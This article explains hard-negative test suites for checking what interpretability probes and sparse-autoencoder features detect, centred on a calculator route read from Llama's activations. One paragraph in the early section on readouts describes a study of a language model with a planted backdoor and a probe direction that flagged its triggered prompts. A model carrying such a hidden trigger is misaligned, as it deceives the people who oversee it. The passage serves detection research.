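# Hard-Negative Test Suites for Claims About Computation Inside Language Models

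## Detectors of internal computation and the inputs that test them

A hard-negative test suite is a set of prompts for checking a claim about what happens inside a language model. The claim is usually that some measurement of the model's internal state shows that the model is carrying out a particular process, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers write prompts that look as if they call for the process but do not, and count how often the measurement is still positive. Typical examples are a sentence that quotes a sum, an instruction not to calculate, and an invoice full of numbers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

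The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring among the safety uses of measuring a model's internal computation. A monitor has to respond to the process it is meant to detect, because one that responded to vocabulary instead would fail as soon as the vocabulary changed.

### From activations to a yes or no

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are its activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, unlike the weights, which stay the same across texts.

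In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have written:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of [attention output(k) + MLP output(k)]

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers, so it is a natural place to look for traces of a computation.

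A detector, in the sense used from here on, is any rule that reads activations and reports that a computation or state is present. The process that it is supposed to detect is the target computation. The simplest detector is a linear probe. Researchers collect activation vectors h from examples with known labels, fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

comes out high on the "yes" examples and low on the others, and then choose a threshold τ. When s exceeds τ, the detector fires. The vector w amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and there is a cheaper way to get one: subtract the average activation on "no" examples from the average on "yes" examples. *REACT* (2026), a method that edits a model's activations while it reasons about a harmful request, uses such a direction as a gate, meaning a detector whose firing switches something else on.

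Sparse autoencoders provide detectors without labeled data. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation vector h from a few entries, called features, of a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where nearly all the numbers in z are zero. Researchers or another language model then name each feature, for example "multiplication", based on the texts that activate it strongly. In one common variant, the JumpReLU autoencoder, training also learns a threshold τ for each feature, and the feature is exactly zero unless its score exceeds τ.

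An accurate probe or a feature with a convincing name provides a readout, which is evidence that information can be decoded from the activations. A readout does not rule out rival explanations, which are accounts of why the detector fires that do not involve the target computation. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for part of speech may be picking up word frequency, because common and rare words differ in their parts of speech. They also describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a planted backdoor. The researchers built a direction from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. It separated the triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a measure of separation) above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would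 have separated them. Such a direction may be a useful alarm, but its accuracy does not establish what it detects.

Two older controls test rival explanations by changing the labels or the model instead of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and a probe might have done this by memorising words. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the probes to predict those tags, a task that only memorisation can solve. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the second probe's success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Researchers still use the gap between the two scores, called selectivity. In *Chain-of-Thought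 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the control labels test whether a probe has merely learned where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. The other control replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still scored 96.3% on the real task when an untrained network sat on top of ELMo's word vectors. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings sparse autoencoders gave features with similar interpretability scores whether the underlying transformer was trained or random, though the features of random transformers tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. Hard negatives change only the input. They test for a different error, in which a detector has memorised nothing and reads something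 the trained model does represent, but not the thing it is supposed to detect.

### A toy detector of multiplication

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to detect when a model is multiplying. The positives are 100 requests such as "What is 84 times 37?", and the negatives are 100 remarks about the weather with no numbers in them. The probe fires on every request and on none of the remarks, so it scores 100%.

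A rule that fires whenever the prompt contains a digit would also score 100%. It agrees with the probe on all 200 prompts, so the test cannot show whether the probe detects multiplication or digits. If the training examples came from the same two groups, the fitting did not favour multiplication over digits either. The weather remarks are easy negatives because they lack the target computation and look nothing like the prompts that have it. A hard negative is also meant to lack the target computation, but it shares surface cues with the true cases, such as the digits, the symbols or the layout.

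The table adds four hard negatives and, for comparison, two rivals that are a little cleverer than the digit rule.

| Prompt | Any digit | "Times" or "×" | Any request for arithmetic | The model is multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True case: What is 84 times 37? | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Easy negative: It may cloud over by evening. | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Quoted: She wrote "84 × 37" on the board and went to lunch. Where did she go? | fires | fires | silent | silent |
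| Forbidden: Do not work out 84 × 37. Just reply "ready". | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| Wrong operation: What is 84 plus 37? | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Invoice: Invoice 8437, 84 chairs, delivered to bay 37. Which bay? | fires | silent | silent | silent |

All four hard negatives distinguish a true detector of multiplication from the digit rule, but the invoice doesn't distinguish it from any other rival in the table. The quoted and forbidden prompts also distinguish it from the rule that responds to a multiplication sign, and only the prompt with the wrong operation distinguishes it from a detector of arithmetic requests in general. A negative is evidence against a rival explanation only if that rival predicts a firing on it, so a thousand more invoices would not help rule out the last two rivals.

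### Request, computation and use

The last column of the table assumes that the model does not multiply on any of the four hard negatives. The prompt's writer cannot guarantee this, because they control only whether the prompt asks for a product. Some layer may compute the product anyway, and the model's output may or may not depend on it. A negative may therefore lack the request, the computation or the use of the result, and in practice it can lack one of these without lacking all three.

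Models can do arithmetic that no one has asked for. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes outputs ending in 5. It fires on "36 + 59", but also when the model is calculating the year of a citation or filling in the values of a spreadsheet, where no one has typed a sum. A suite that labeled such texts as negatives would count correct activations as false positives.

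A prompt can also require addition without containing the usual surface cues. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Its opening example, a question about an appointment six months after August, contains no digit or plus sign, so a suite that sorted prompts by their symbols would misclassify it as non-arithmetic.

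*The Validation Gap* (2025) studies how models handle arithmetic errors, including cases where they compute a result but don't use it. Some of its prompts contain a wrong result, a wrong final answer, or the same error in both places. A probe recovers the correct result perfectly from the higher layers, yet the models fail to use it to validate the arithmetic in the prompt. In these cases, a detector of "the model has computed the sum" should fire, but a detector of "the model is relying on the sum" should not.

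Most hard-negative suites label prompts by what the text asks for, so they control the request but not what the model computes. This makes the score ambiguous. If the detector fires on the quoted product, it may have responded to the multiplication sign, or the model may have multiplied unasked. If it doesn't fire, it may be right, or it may have missed a multiplication, which the suite will record as a success. In the toy example, the wrong-operation prompt looks like the safest of the four, because adding gives the model an obvious use for the numbers other than multiplying them. The invoice prompt is safe only because it gives a bay number. If it gave a quantity and a unit price instead, a model might well work out the total.

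To find out whether the computation took place, researchers need some evidence from inside the model that does not come from the detector under test. To find out whether the model used the result, they need an intervention, a change to the activations followed by a look at the behaviour. In one such method, amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

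h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w,

and let the model carry on with h′. If its performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, though removal can also damage other information that lies nearby. If nothing changes, the matter stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for refusals in *Position*. If a probe on a layer predicts that a model will refuse, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal. Hard negatives are useful because they make an association between detector and process much harder to explain by surface cues, but the evidence is still an association.

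### The detector that never fires

A detector passes any suite made up only of negatives if its threshold is so high that no activation reaches it. Its false-fire rate (the share of negatives on which it fires) is then zero. Pooled accuracy can hide this flaw. With 400 hard negatives and 100 true cases, a detector that never fires is right 80% of the time.

A paper therefore has to report the false-fire rate beside the hit rate, the share of true cases on which the detector fires, and measure both at the same threshold, because changing the threshold can change both. After fitting the gate's direction, *REACT*'s developers set its threshold using 180 further prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. They ruled out every threshold with a false-fire rate above 5%, which allows at most four firings on the 90 harmless prompts, and from the rest chose the one that caught the most harmful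 requests. They then froze the threshold before generating any test results. Otherwise, a researcher could raise it after seeing which negatives made the detector fire, and a false-fire rate of zero would mean little.

A detector can miss true cases even without a high threshold. In a sparse autoencoder, a specific feature can take over some of the cases a general one should catch, so that a feature for "multiplication" stays off whenever a feature for "multiplication by ten" is on. This is called absorption. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, ask auditors to check for it by measuring how many of the true cases a feature catches. A suite of negatives can't reveal absorption, which can only make the feature look more selective.

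Recent work on arithmetic reports both accuracy and false triggers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) grafts an exact arithmetic circuit into the weights of existing models. It includes an accuracy test, in which each of two models solved 1,193 of 1,200 unseen problems, and a false-trigger test of 10,500 items in 17 categories. Videla's *Arithmetic Without Numbers* also reports accuracy on true requests and the false-fire rate for Rune, a system that calls a calculator based on a model's activations. The ratio of hit rate to false-fire rate, called the likelihood ratio, determines how strongly a single firing counts as evidence.

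The true cases also need varied wording. A rule that fires only on prompts that begin "What is" and contain the word "times" would fire on all the true cases in the toy example, provided they share one template, and on none of the four hard negatives. The table therefore cannot distinguish this rule from a detector of multiplication. Adding a true case with different wording would fix this, but adding more negatives of the same kinds would not. For example, the rule would miss "How many seats are there in eighty-four rows of thirty-seven?" because it has no digits and no "times", but a model that answers it correctly has almost certainly multiplied.

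## The Rune arithmetic suite: 10,200 prompts on which a calculator should stay silent

Rune, a project that Alvaro Videla published in June 2026, began as an attempt to find the mechanism a language model uses for a calculation, replace its unreliable part with an exact one, and let the model continue as if it had done the calculation itself. That did not work, and the project became a detector connected to a calculator. The detector reads the model's activations, and if they indicate a request for one of four operations on two whole numbers, it passes the operation and the numbers to Python. Videla tested it on 10,200 hard negatives, which are prompts that should not trigger a call to Python, and it made no calls.

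### One prompt through the route

Videla's running example is "What is the gcd of 84 and 36?" The greatest common divisor (gcd) is 12. The model is Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, which Videla kept frozen, meaning he did not train it further. Its tokenizer converts the prompt into token IDs, the whole numbers that stand for tokens, and the model processes them as usual while the surrounding program records activations.

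Two gates then read those activations. The operation gate identifies which supported operation the prompt calls for: multiplication, division with remainder, gcd or lcm (least common multiple). The safety gate determines whether a calculator call is appropriate. Videla allowed labeled examples for calibrating such readouts, but not labels at runtime.

If the gates open, the route reads the operands at layer 22 of the model's 32. Llama's tokenizer splits long numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so 84 is one chunk and 5924 is two. An attention-based rule selects the positions that carry operand chunks, and a probe decodes a value from each. The late layer matters to Videla's claim because in the first few layers, the activation at the position of "84" is still close to a copy of the token, and he considers reading it there too close to parsing the text.

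Python runs only after these steps produce the tuple (gcd, 84, 36), and it returns 12. Llama does not compute this answer, and the route does not write it back into Llama's activations.

According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, an earlier system called OccamLLM uses a small decoder to read the operation from the hidden states of Llama 3, but takes the numbers from the text with a string parser. Rune's rules forbid using a parser to get the numbers.

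### Why the route had to work without the text

A regular expression, a pattern for matching text, could find "gcd" and the two numbers in the example without any language model. The answer would be right but would show nothing about Llama. Videla therefore barred the route from using the prompt text, regular-expression matches, and the operation and operands stored by the test program.

He also barred gold answers, the correct results used for scoring, because of an earlier mistake. Videla had found states in Llama's late layers that he could set to make the model print a chosen group of digits. This looked like progress towards arithmetic, but if the experimenter uses the known answer to choose the state, the test only measures whether the model can print a number it was given.

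The rules leave the token IDs available, and anyone with Llama's tokenizer can turn those back into text. The *Goal B3 Final Frozen Preregistration* (2026), the plan Videla fixed for the final runs, closes this gap by also barring numbers recovered by decoding the tokens. "Goal B3" is the project's label for this stage.

Videla ran a replay audit to check that the route had used only what it was allowed to use. For each of the 15,558 test prompts in the project's two final benchmarks (11,736 in one and 3,822 in the other), he saved a bundle of the permitted material, leaving out every forbidden field. The route reproduced its result from the bundle alone every time, and the audit found no forbidden fields in the bundles.

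The replay audit is good evidence that the numbers did not leak in from a parser or from the test program. It does not test whether the gates merely respond to wording. Activations carry plenty of information about wording, so a gate that had only learned to respond to the word "multiply" would replay just as faithfully as one that recognises a request for multiplication in any form.

### What earlier versions responded to

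Rune's early versions had trouble with changes in wording. In the project essay *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?*, Videla recounts that he could often decode the operands, but the operation was much harder to decode reliably. Some of his probes scored well until he changed the phrasing. "What is the product of" and "multiply" produce different activations, and the probes had learned to detect particular phrases instead of the operation.

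Some versions also fired on quoted expressions. Others rejected true requests when the prompt contained many distracting numbers, and others found the right numbers in clean symbolic prompts but not in stories. Videla gives no counts for these failures and does not trace which change fixed which one, so the size of each problem is unknown. But the failures show that prompts of these kinds could catch a faulty detector. If no version of Rune had failed on a quoted sum, the final zero might only have meant that quoted sums were too easy.

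The preregistration addresses both types of error. For missed requests, it names three families, a family being a group of prompts made from one template or one idea. They add distractors before, between or after the operands of a true request. For false fires, it names four more:

- quoted-expression negatives, which mention an expression without asking for its value;
- do-not-compute negatives, which contain a calculation and tell the model not to carry it out;
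- wrong-operation controls, which keep the operands and change the requested operation;
- natural numeric negatives, which the plan does not define but which are presumably ordinary texts with numbers in them.

### The frozen settings

The preregistration carries the date 2 June 2026. In it, Videla fixed these settings for the gates and the operand readout:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation gate: minimum threshold | 0.65 |
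| Operation gate: negative margin | 0.05 |
| Safety gate: minimum threshold | 0.65 |
| Safety gate: negative margin | 0.05 |
| Operand pair threshold, multiplication | 0.05 |
| Operand pair threshold, other three operations | 0.20 |
| Chunk position threshold | 0.50 |
| Chunk value margin | 0.00 |

The route accepts operands from 0 to 9,999 and answers of at most 12 generated tokens. The plan does not explain how the route calculates the scores or what the "negative margin" is a margin over. The word "minimum" suggests that a run could set a gate's threshold above 0.65 after calibration, in which case Videla froze only the minimum value. He also gives no reason for the lower pair threshold for multiplication. If that threshold is a minimum confidence, multiplication should have been the easiest of the four operations to trigger by mistake.

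To pass, the route had to keep its false-fire rate at or below 0.01, or at most 102 firings on the 10,200 negatives. It also had to raise the share of exact answers by at least 20 percentage points for each operation and decode both operands correctly in at least 80% of the true requests on which it fired.

When Videla froze the settings, he had already seen earlier versions of the route succeed and fail on similar material, so the settings could reflect what he learned from those runs. He notes in the plan that strong results already existed and that he must label them as retrospective.

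### No fires on the negatives, and most true requests answered

The *Goal B3 Independent Hard-Negative Summary* breaks the negatives down into six categories:

| Category | Prompts | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted arithmetic | 1,200 | 0 |
| Do not compute | 1,200 | 0 |
| Wrong operation, same numbers | 3,600 | 0 |
| Tables, logs, code and invoices | 2,400 | 0 |
| Distractor-heavy number text | 600 | 0 |
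| Decimals, signs and out-of-domain cases | 1,200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,200 | 0 |

The observed rate is zero in every row, but the true rate could be slightly above zero, especially in the row with only 600 prompts.

The targets are the true requests, on which the route should fire. The main benchmark has 1,536 of them, and its results are in a *Goal B3 Benchmark Cross-Seed Summary* that averages three runs with different random seeds. A second *Goal B3 Benchmark Cross-Seed Summary* covers 1,233 targets from the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset, a collection of generated school-style questions. Videla kept only the questions that his code could map to a supported operation on two integers. This left 69 multiplication questions, and he expected about 27 of them to reach the final test, fewer than the 50 the plan required.

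The table gives the share of exact answers. The figures for Llama alone are the accuracy with the route minus the reported gain.

| Operation | Main: Llama alone | Main: with route | DeepMind: Llama alone | DeepMind: with route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.3% | 86.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Division with remainder | 21.6% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 99.2% |
| gcd | 32.8% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 100% |
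| lcm | 0.3% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% |

The route raised Llama's accuracy, so its zero firings on the negatives do not come from a detector that never works. The summaries do not report how often it fired on the target prompts, but the accuracy sets a lower limit. Llama alone gets almost no multiplications right, so nearly every correct product must come from a firing, and the route must have fired on at least 85% of the multiplication targets. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 97% for lcm but only 59% for gcd, because Llama solves a third of the gcd prompts unaided and the route may have stayed silent on some of those. When the route fired in the main benchmark, it decoded both operands correctly at least 96.5% of the time for every operation and seed.

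In the multiplication row, Llama printed the correct product on about one target in 75, yet the route fired on most targets. Its firing therefore can't be a reliable sign that Llama has worked out the product and is about to print it. Llama may do the multiplication incorrectly, or compute the correct product in some layer and lose it before the output. Videla writes that the activations carry a description of the calculation, meaning the operation and the operands. The results support that reading without requiring any multiplication inside Llama. As in most suites, the labels depend on what the prompt requests, not on what Llama computes.

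Videla gives three examples each of targets and negatives. One target reads "Calculate the highest common factor of 5924 and 1024." The route should fire on it and return 4. One negative describes a reporter who typed "144 / 12" into her notes, although her story was about a basketball game. Another describes a woman who writes "gcd(48, 18) = 6" on a whiteboard and then changes the subject to budgets of 200 and 300. This second negative is a hard test for a number detector because it contains the name of a supported operation, two valid operands and two other numbers that could be mistaken for operands.

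All three published targets are questions or commands, and all three published negatives are plain statements. A rule that fires on any question or command but on no statement would sort these six correctly without recognising any arithmetic. The wrong-operation controls should expose such a rule, because they also contain requests. They are the largest category too, so their content matters a good deal.

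### What "wrong operation" means with four right ones

In the toy suite for multiplication, addition was clearly a wrong operation. But Rune supports four operations, and the project's files can be read in two ways.

The prompts may ask for something that Rune does not support, such as addition. The calculator should then not fire. If it does, the route has misclassified a request for a sum as a request for, say, a product. This fits Videla's general description of a hard negative as a prompt that should not trigger a calculator call.

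Or Videla may have tested each operation separately and used the other three as its negatives. "What is the gcd of 84 and 36?" would then be a negative for the multiplication test, although the complete route should answer it. The benchmark summary gives this reading some support because it lists a separate total and false-fire rate for each operation. The count of 3,600 also fits, since four operations with three alternatives each and 300 prompts per combination give that number. But three unsupported operations for each supported one would give the same number, so the count does not show which reading is right.

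Under the first reading, the 3,600 zeros show that the route can distinguish its four operations from other arithmetic. Under the second, they show only that it can distinguish the four from each other, so a request for a sum might still trigger it. The published summaries and the plan do not settle which reading is right, but the prompts themselves would.

### How independent the negatives were

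The independence claimed in the audit's title is from the true requests, not from the person who built the detector. Videla explains on the project's companion page that he generated the negatives separately from the positive benchmark but within the project, and that a suite generated independently of the project would be the next stronger test. Someone who knows how a gate works, and which prompts have fooled it before, tends to write the kinds of negatives they have already thought of.

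The audit was also probably not a second experiment. Its summary lists 11,736 records, of which 10,200 are negatives. The main benchmark also has 11,736 prompts, and subtracting its 1,536 targets leaves exactly 10,200. Most likely, Videla recounted the main benchmark's negatives by category, which fits his own notes' description of the exercise as a "denominator audit". If so, the zero false fires in the benchmark summary and in the audit are the same result, and nobody should count it twice. The DeepMind benchmark adds 2,589 non-target prompts, also with no false fires, but its summary does not break these prompts down by kind.

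The plan's four families also became six categories in the audit. Three of the names match. The other three categories, which contain 4,200 prompts in total, may all be subdivisions of the natural numeric negatives, but no file gives the mapping. This is a smaller worry because the six categories together cover every non-target prompt in the benchmark, and there were no firings in any of them.

The gates may also have been fitted on prompts from the same families as the test, which would be a more serious problem. The plan sets `fit_b3_aug_n_per_family` to 20 without explanation. The name suggests that Videla added 20 examples from each family to the data for fitting the gates. If these included the negative families, the gates had already been fitted on quoted expressions and do-not-compute instructions before the test.

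The counts also support this. The plan specifies 250 prompts per adversarial family for each of the three seeds. In the *Goal B3 Claim-Control Note* (2026), which sets out how he may describe the result, Videla estimates that 40% of a set of questions ends up in the locked part, which is reserved for the final test. That would be 100 prompts per family for each seed, or 300 over three seeds, and every category count in the audit is a multiple of 300. The target count fits too. With 80 prompts per family, the locked part would hold 32, and 1,536 is 48 times 32. So the benchmark probably drew each family from one source and held back 40% of it. The files do not establish whether Videla used the other 60% to fit or calibrate the gates, though that would have been the obvious use for it.

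If he did, the zero is still informative, because the gates did not fire on thousands of prompts that were not used to fit them, with new numbers and perhaps new sentences around them. But the test would then cover only new examples of familiar kinds. A gate could learn to stay off when a prompt contains the phrase "do not calculate", and pass all 1,200 do-not-compute negatives that way. To rule this out, Videla would have to leave one family out of the fitting and test on it, or let someone else write the negatives.

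### What the claim-control note allows

Videla's claim-control note, written on 3 June 2026 after the final benchmark runs, permits only the claim that, on the current benchmarks, readouts of Llama's activations can supply a calculator with an operation and its operands, without a parser. It rules out claiming that Llama's own arithmetic has become exact, or that Rune replaces an internal mechanism and lets the model resume from the corrected state.

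The second of these is an easy mistake to make because writing results back into the model was the original plan. Hackaday's *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (2026) describes Rune as putting the correct result back into the inference process and letting it continue, and reports that the attempt failed. Videla did try this, but writing corrected information into single sites in the residual stream gave no better accuracy than correcting the output token, and it disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. The calculator route that produced the results above does not write anything back.

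The note also forbids the sentence "All final Goal B3 gates passed", because the causal interchange tests fell short. In these tests, Videla runs the model on two prompts, a donor and a recipient, and copies the donor's selected operand chunks at layer 22 into the recipient. Suppose the donor prompt is for the gcd of 90 and 36, and the recipient prompt is for the gcd of 84 and 36. If the route takes its operands from those chunks, it should now decode 90 and 36 and return 18 instead of 12. As a control, he copies randomly chosen chunks that the route had not selected, which should not have this effect.

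The *Goal B3 Causal Interchange Cross-Seed Summary* reports that the decoded operands and the final answer followed the donor in every pair and in none of the controls. But the plan required at least 50 pairs for each operation, and only division with remainder met that minimum, with 75. Gcd had 18 and lcm had 20. The plan's acceptance rules require causal validation at this scale, so Rune's final result is not a full pass by Videla's own standard.

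More pairs would fix the statistics but not a limit in the design. The test replaces operand chunks at layer 22, where the decoder reads them, so we would expect the decoder to follow the donor. Python then computes with whatever operands it receives. The test confirms that the route gets its operands from the selected chunks, but it does not measure whether Llama relies on those chunks. To measure that, Videla would have to make the same swap, let Llama answer without the calculator, and see whether its answer moved from 12 towards 18. The swaps also don't test the two gates, which are the main focus of the hard negatives.

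The last restriction concerns other models. The plan called for either an attempt on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B or a documented failure. A first diagnostic used a synthetic stand-in for the model and, according to the note, must not be cited as evidence of transfer. Videla then tested the real model, sampling positions where the numbers enter the prompt and where the answer begins. The share of operand pairs recovered was 0.000, even when he ignored their order. He concludes that a route through activations is not portable in the way a text parser is. Recovering no pairs even where the numbers enter is more likely to mean that the readout does not fit Qwen than that Qwen lacks the information. If such a route stays silent whenever it finds no operands, it would also pass all 10,200 hard negatives on Qwen.

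## Quoted expressions and cue words without the process

Philosophers of language distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. The sentence "84 × 37 is more than 3,000" uses the expression, so its truth depends on the product. The sentence 'She wrote "84 × 37" on the board' only mentions it, so the product doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes quotation as a context in which replacing an expression with another that stands for the same thing can make a true sentence false. The product is 3,108, and replacing "84 × 37" with "3,108" keeps the first sentence true but makes the second false, because that is not what she wrote. A model can therefore process a quoted product correctly without calculating it, which makes quoted expressions natural hard negatives.

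Putting an expression in quotation marks does not guarantee that a reader can ignore its value. *Uses of Mention* (1999), a Harvard dissertation, argues that people often use and mention an expression at the same time. 'His answer to "84 × 37" was eight too low' quotes the expression, but a reader who wants to know what he answered still needs the product. Writers of quoted-expression negatives have to check that neither the story nor the question depends on the value.

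A detector fitted on requests and weather remarks, like the toy probe, may fail to distinguish use from mention, because the expression separates those examples just as well as the request does. Where the detector reads in the prompt also matters. Llama, Gemma and most other language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a prompt quotes "84 × 37" and then asks a question, the activations at the expression are the same whatever the question is, so a detector that reads only there cannot detect whether a request follows. Taking the highest score over all positions, a common choice, does not help if the score at the expression is already above the threshold.

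### One expression in three prompts

A small set of matched prompts can test for this. The table compares two rival rules with a true detector of multiplication.

| Prompt | Any "×" | "×" outside quotation marks | The model is multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested: What is 84 × 37? | fires | fires | fires |
| Quoted: She wrote "84 × 37" on the board before lunch. What did she write on? | fires | silent | silent |
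| Quoted, then requested: She wrote "84 × 37" on the board before lunch. What does it equal? | fires | silent | fires |

As in the toy suite, the prompt that only quotes the expression exposes a rule that fires on any multiplication sign. It does not expose a rule that stays off whenever there are quotation marks, because staying off is correct for that prompt. Only the prompt that quotes the expression and then asks for its value catches this second rule. That prompt is a positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes, provided the model itself outputs 3,108. Videla's plan for Rune lists no family of such requests, so a gate that stayed off at every quotation mark would have passed all of Rune's quoted prompts.

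The two prompts about the board form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the final question. Both questions deliberately begin with "What". If the quoted prompt instead asked where she went, a rule that checked for "×" together with "What" would classify all three prompts correctly.

### The same problem in hate-speech detection

Content moderation faced this problem earlier, because a comment that quotes abuse to condemn it contains the same words as the abuse. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a suite of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech classifiers, after interviewing 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate. In 173 of them, the writer quotes a hateful statement to denounce it. Perspective, Google's moderation tool, flagged 98.6% of the texts that openly dehumanise a group, but also 84.4% of these denouncements. Two classifiers built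 on the language model BERT flagged 73% and 67% of the denouncements. A second commercial tool, SiftNinja, flagged only 20% of them, but it also caught only 9% of the hateful texts in the suite, so that low rate is not evidence that it recognised quotation.

Language models made similar errors a few years later. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether comments used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Quotation marks can go with more false positives as well as fewer. In a separate task, labelling texts as misinformation or not, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the rebuttals that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not. The percentages suggest that only about 20 rebuttals had quotation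 marks, so the gap is uncertain. Gligorić and colleagues had expected it because, they argued, people who quote verbatim tend to repeat harsher language.

A better prompt fixed much of this. When Gligorić and colleagues added a definition of the distinction, some examples and an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's false alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. Its hit rate on actual hate speech fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

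In a more recent test, a frontier model made no errors. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 163 minimal pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and gave a system credit for a pair only if it labeled both members correctly. In 72 of the pairs, one comment uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. The best of the simpler classifiers got about four in five of these pairs right. It labeled all 72 condemnations correctly, and would have looked perfect if tested only on those, but it missed 14 of the 72 comments that used the slur. The same scoring rule suits the three prompts about 84 × 37, where a detector should get credit only if it is right on all three.

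These tests measure a system's output, so they do not establish what a probe of its internals detects. A model that labels every pair correctly must represent the difference between using an expression and mentioning it somewhere, but a probe may still read a direction that does not encode that difference.

### Features that separate reasoning text from other text

The surface cues for a process as broad as reasoning are mostly words and stock phrases, such as "therefore", "wait" and "first, I need to". Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" in sparse autoencoders by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on other text, or by starting from a list of reasoning words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reported in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that amplifying such features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the model's reasoning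 by 20.5%.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (ICML 2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features detect reasoning or only its vocabulary. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning across many domains and much less on other text, does not fire on other text merely because it contains a phrase typical of reasoning, and stays stable when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

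They chose candidates separately for each configuration, which in the main experiments was a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The datasets were s1K-1.1, with written-out reasoning for 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and a general collection that ranges from science to everyday decisions. They sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large corpus of web pages, books and articles, and cut each to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. For each text they recorded the feature's highest activation at any token, and then calculated an effect size known as Cohen's d:

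d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning text scores higher than a random non-reasoning text 71% of the time. The candidates therefore separated the two kinds of text, but with considerable overlap.

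### Inserting a feature's favourite words

The first test adds the cue words to text without adding the reasoning. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked single tokens and sequences of two and three tokens in the reasoning texts by how strongly the feature responded to them on average. They then inserted a few of the top-ranked items into ordinary passages from the Pile. If a feature responded most to "First", "I" and "need", for instance, they might put these three tokens in front of a passage about a football club. This would add no reasoning to the passage, so if the feature detects reasoning, its response should hardly change.

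They inserted tokens in eight ways. Some methods put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for random words. Others inserted two-token or three-token sequences, or kept a token together with the words that usually precede it. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, using the same formula for d, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. The table gives their cut-offs and the totals over the 14 main configurations.

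| Class | Effect of insertion | Significance | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | p ≥ 0.05 in the latter case | 364 (26%) |

The share of candidates that responded at least weakly ranged from 45% to 90% across these configurations. Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations, and in the other eight, which used other models or ranked features differently, the share ranged from 43% to 96%.

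Picking the strongest of eight effects produces few false positives by chance here. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so noise alone would push a given method past 0.2 about once in 1,300 tries. Across all eight methods, fewer than 1% of candidates would pass by chance. But the rule does change what the result means, because a feature counts as token-driven if any one of the eight methods raises its activation, even if it doesn't respond to the other seven.

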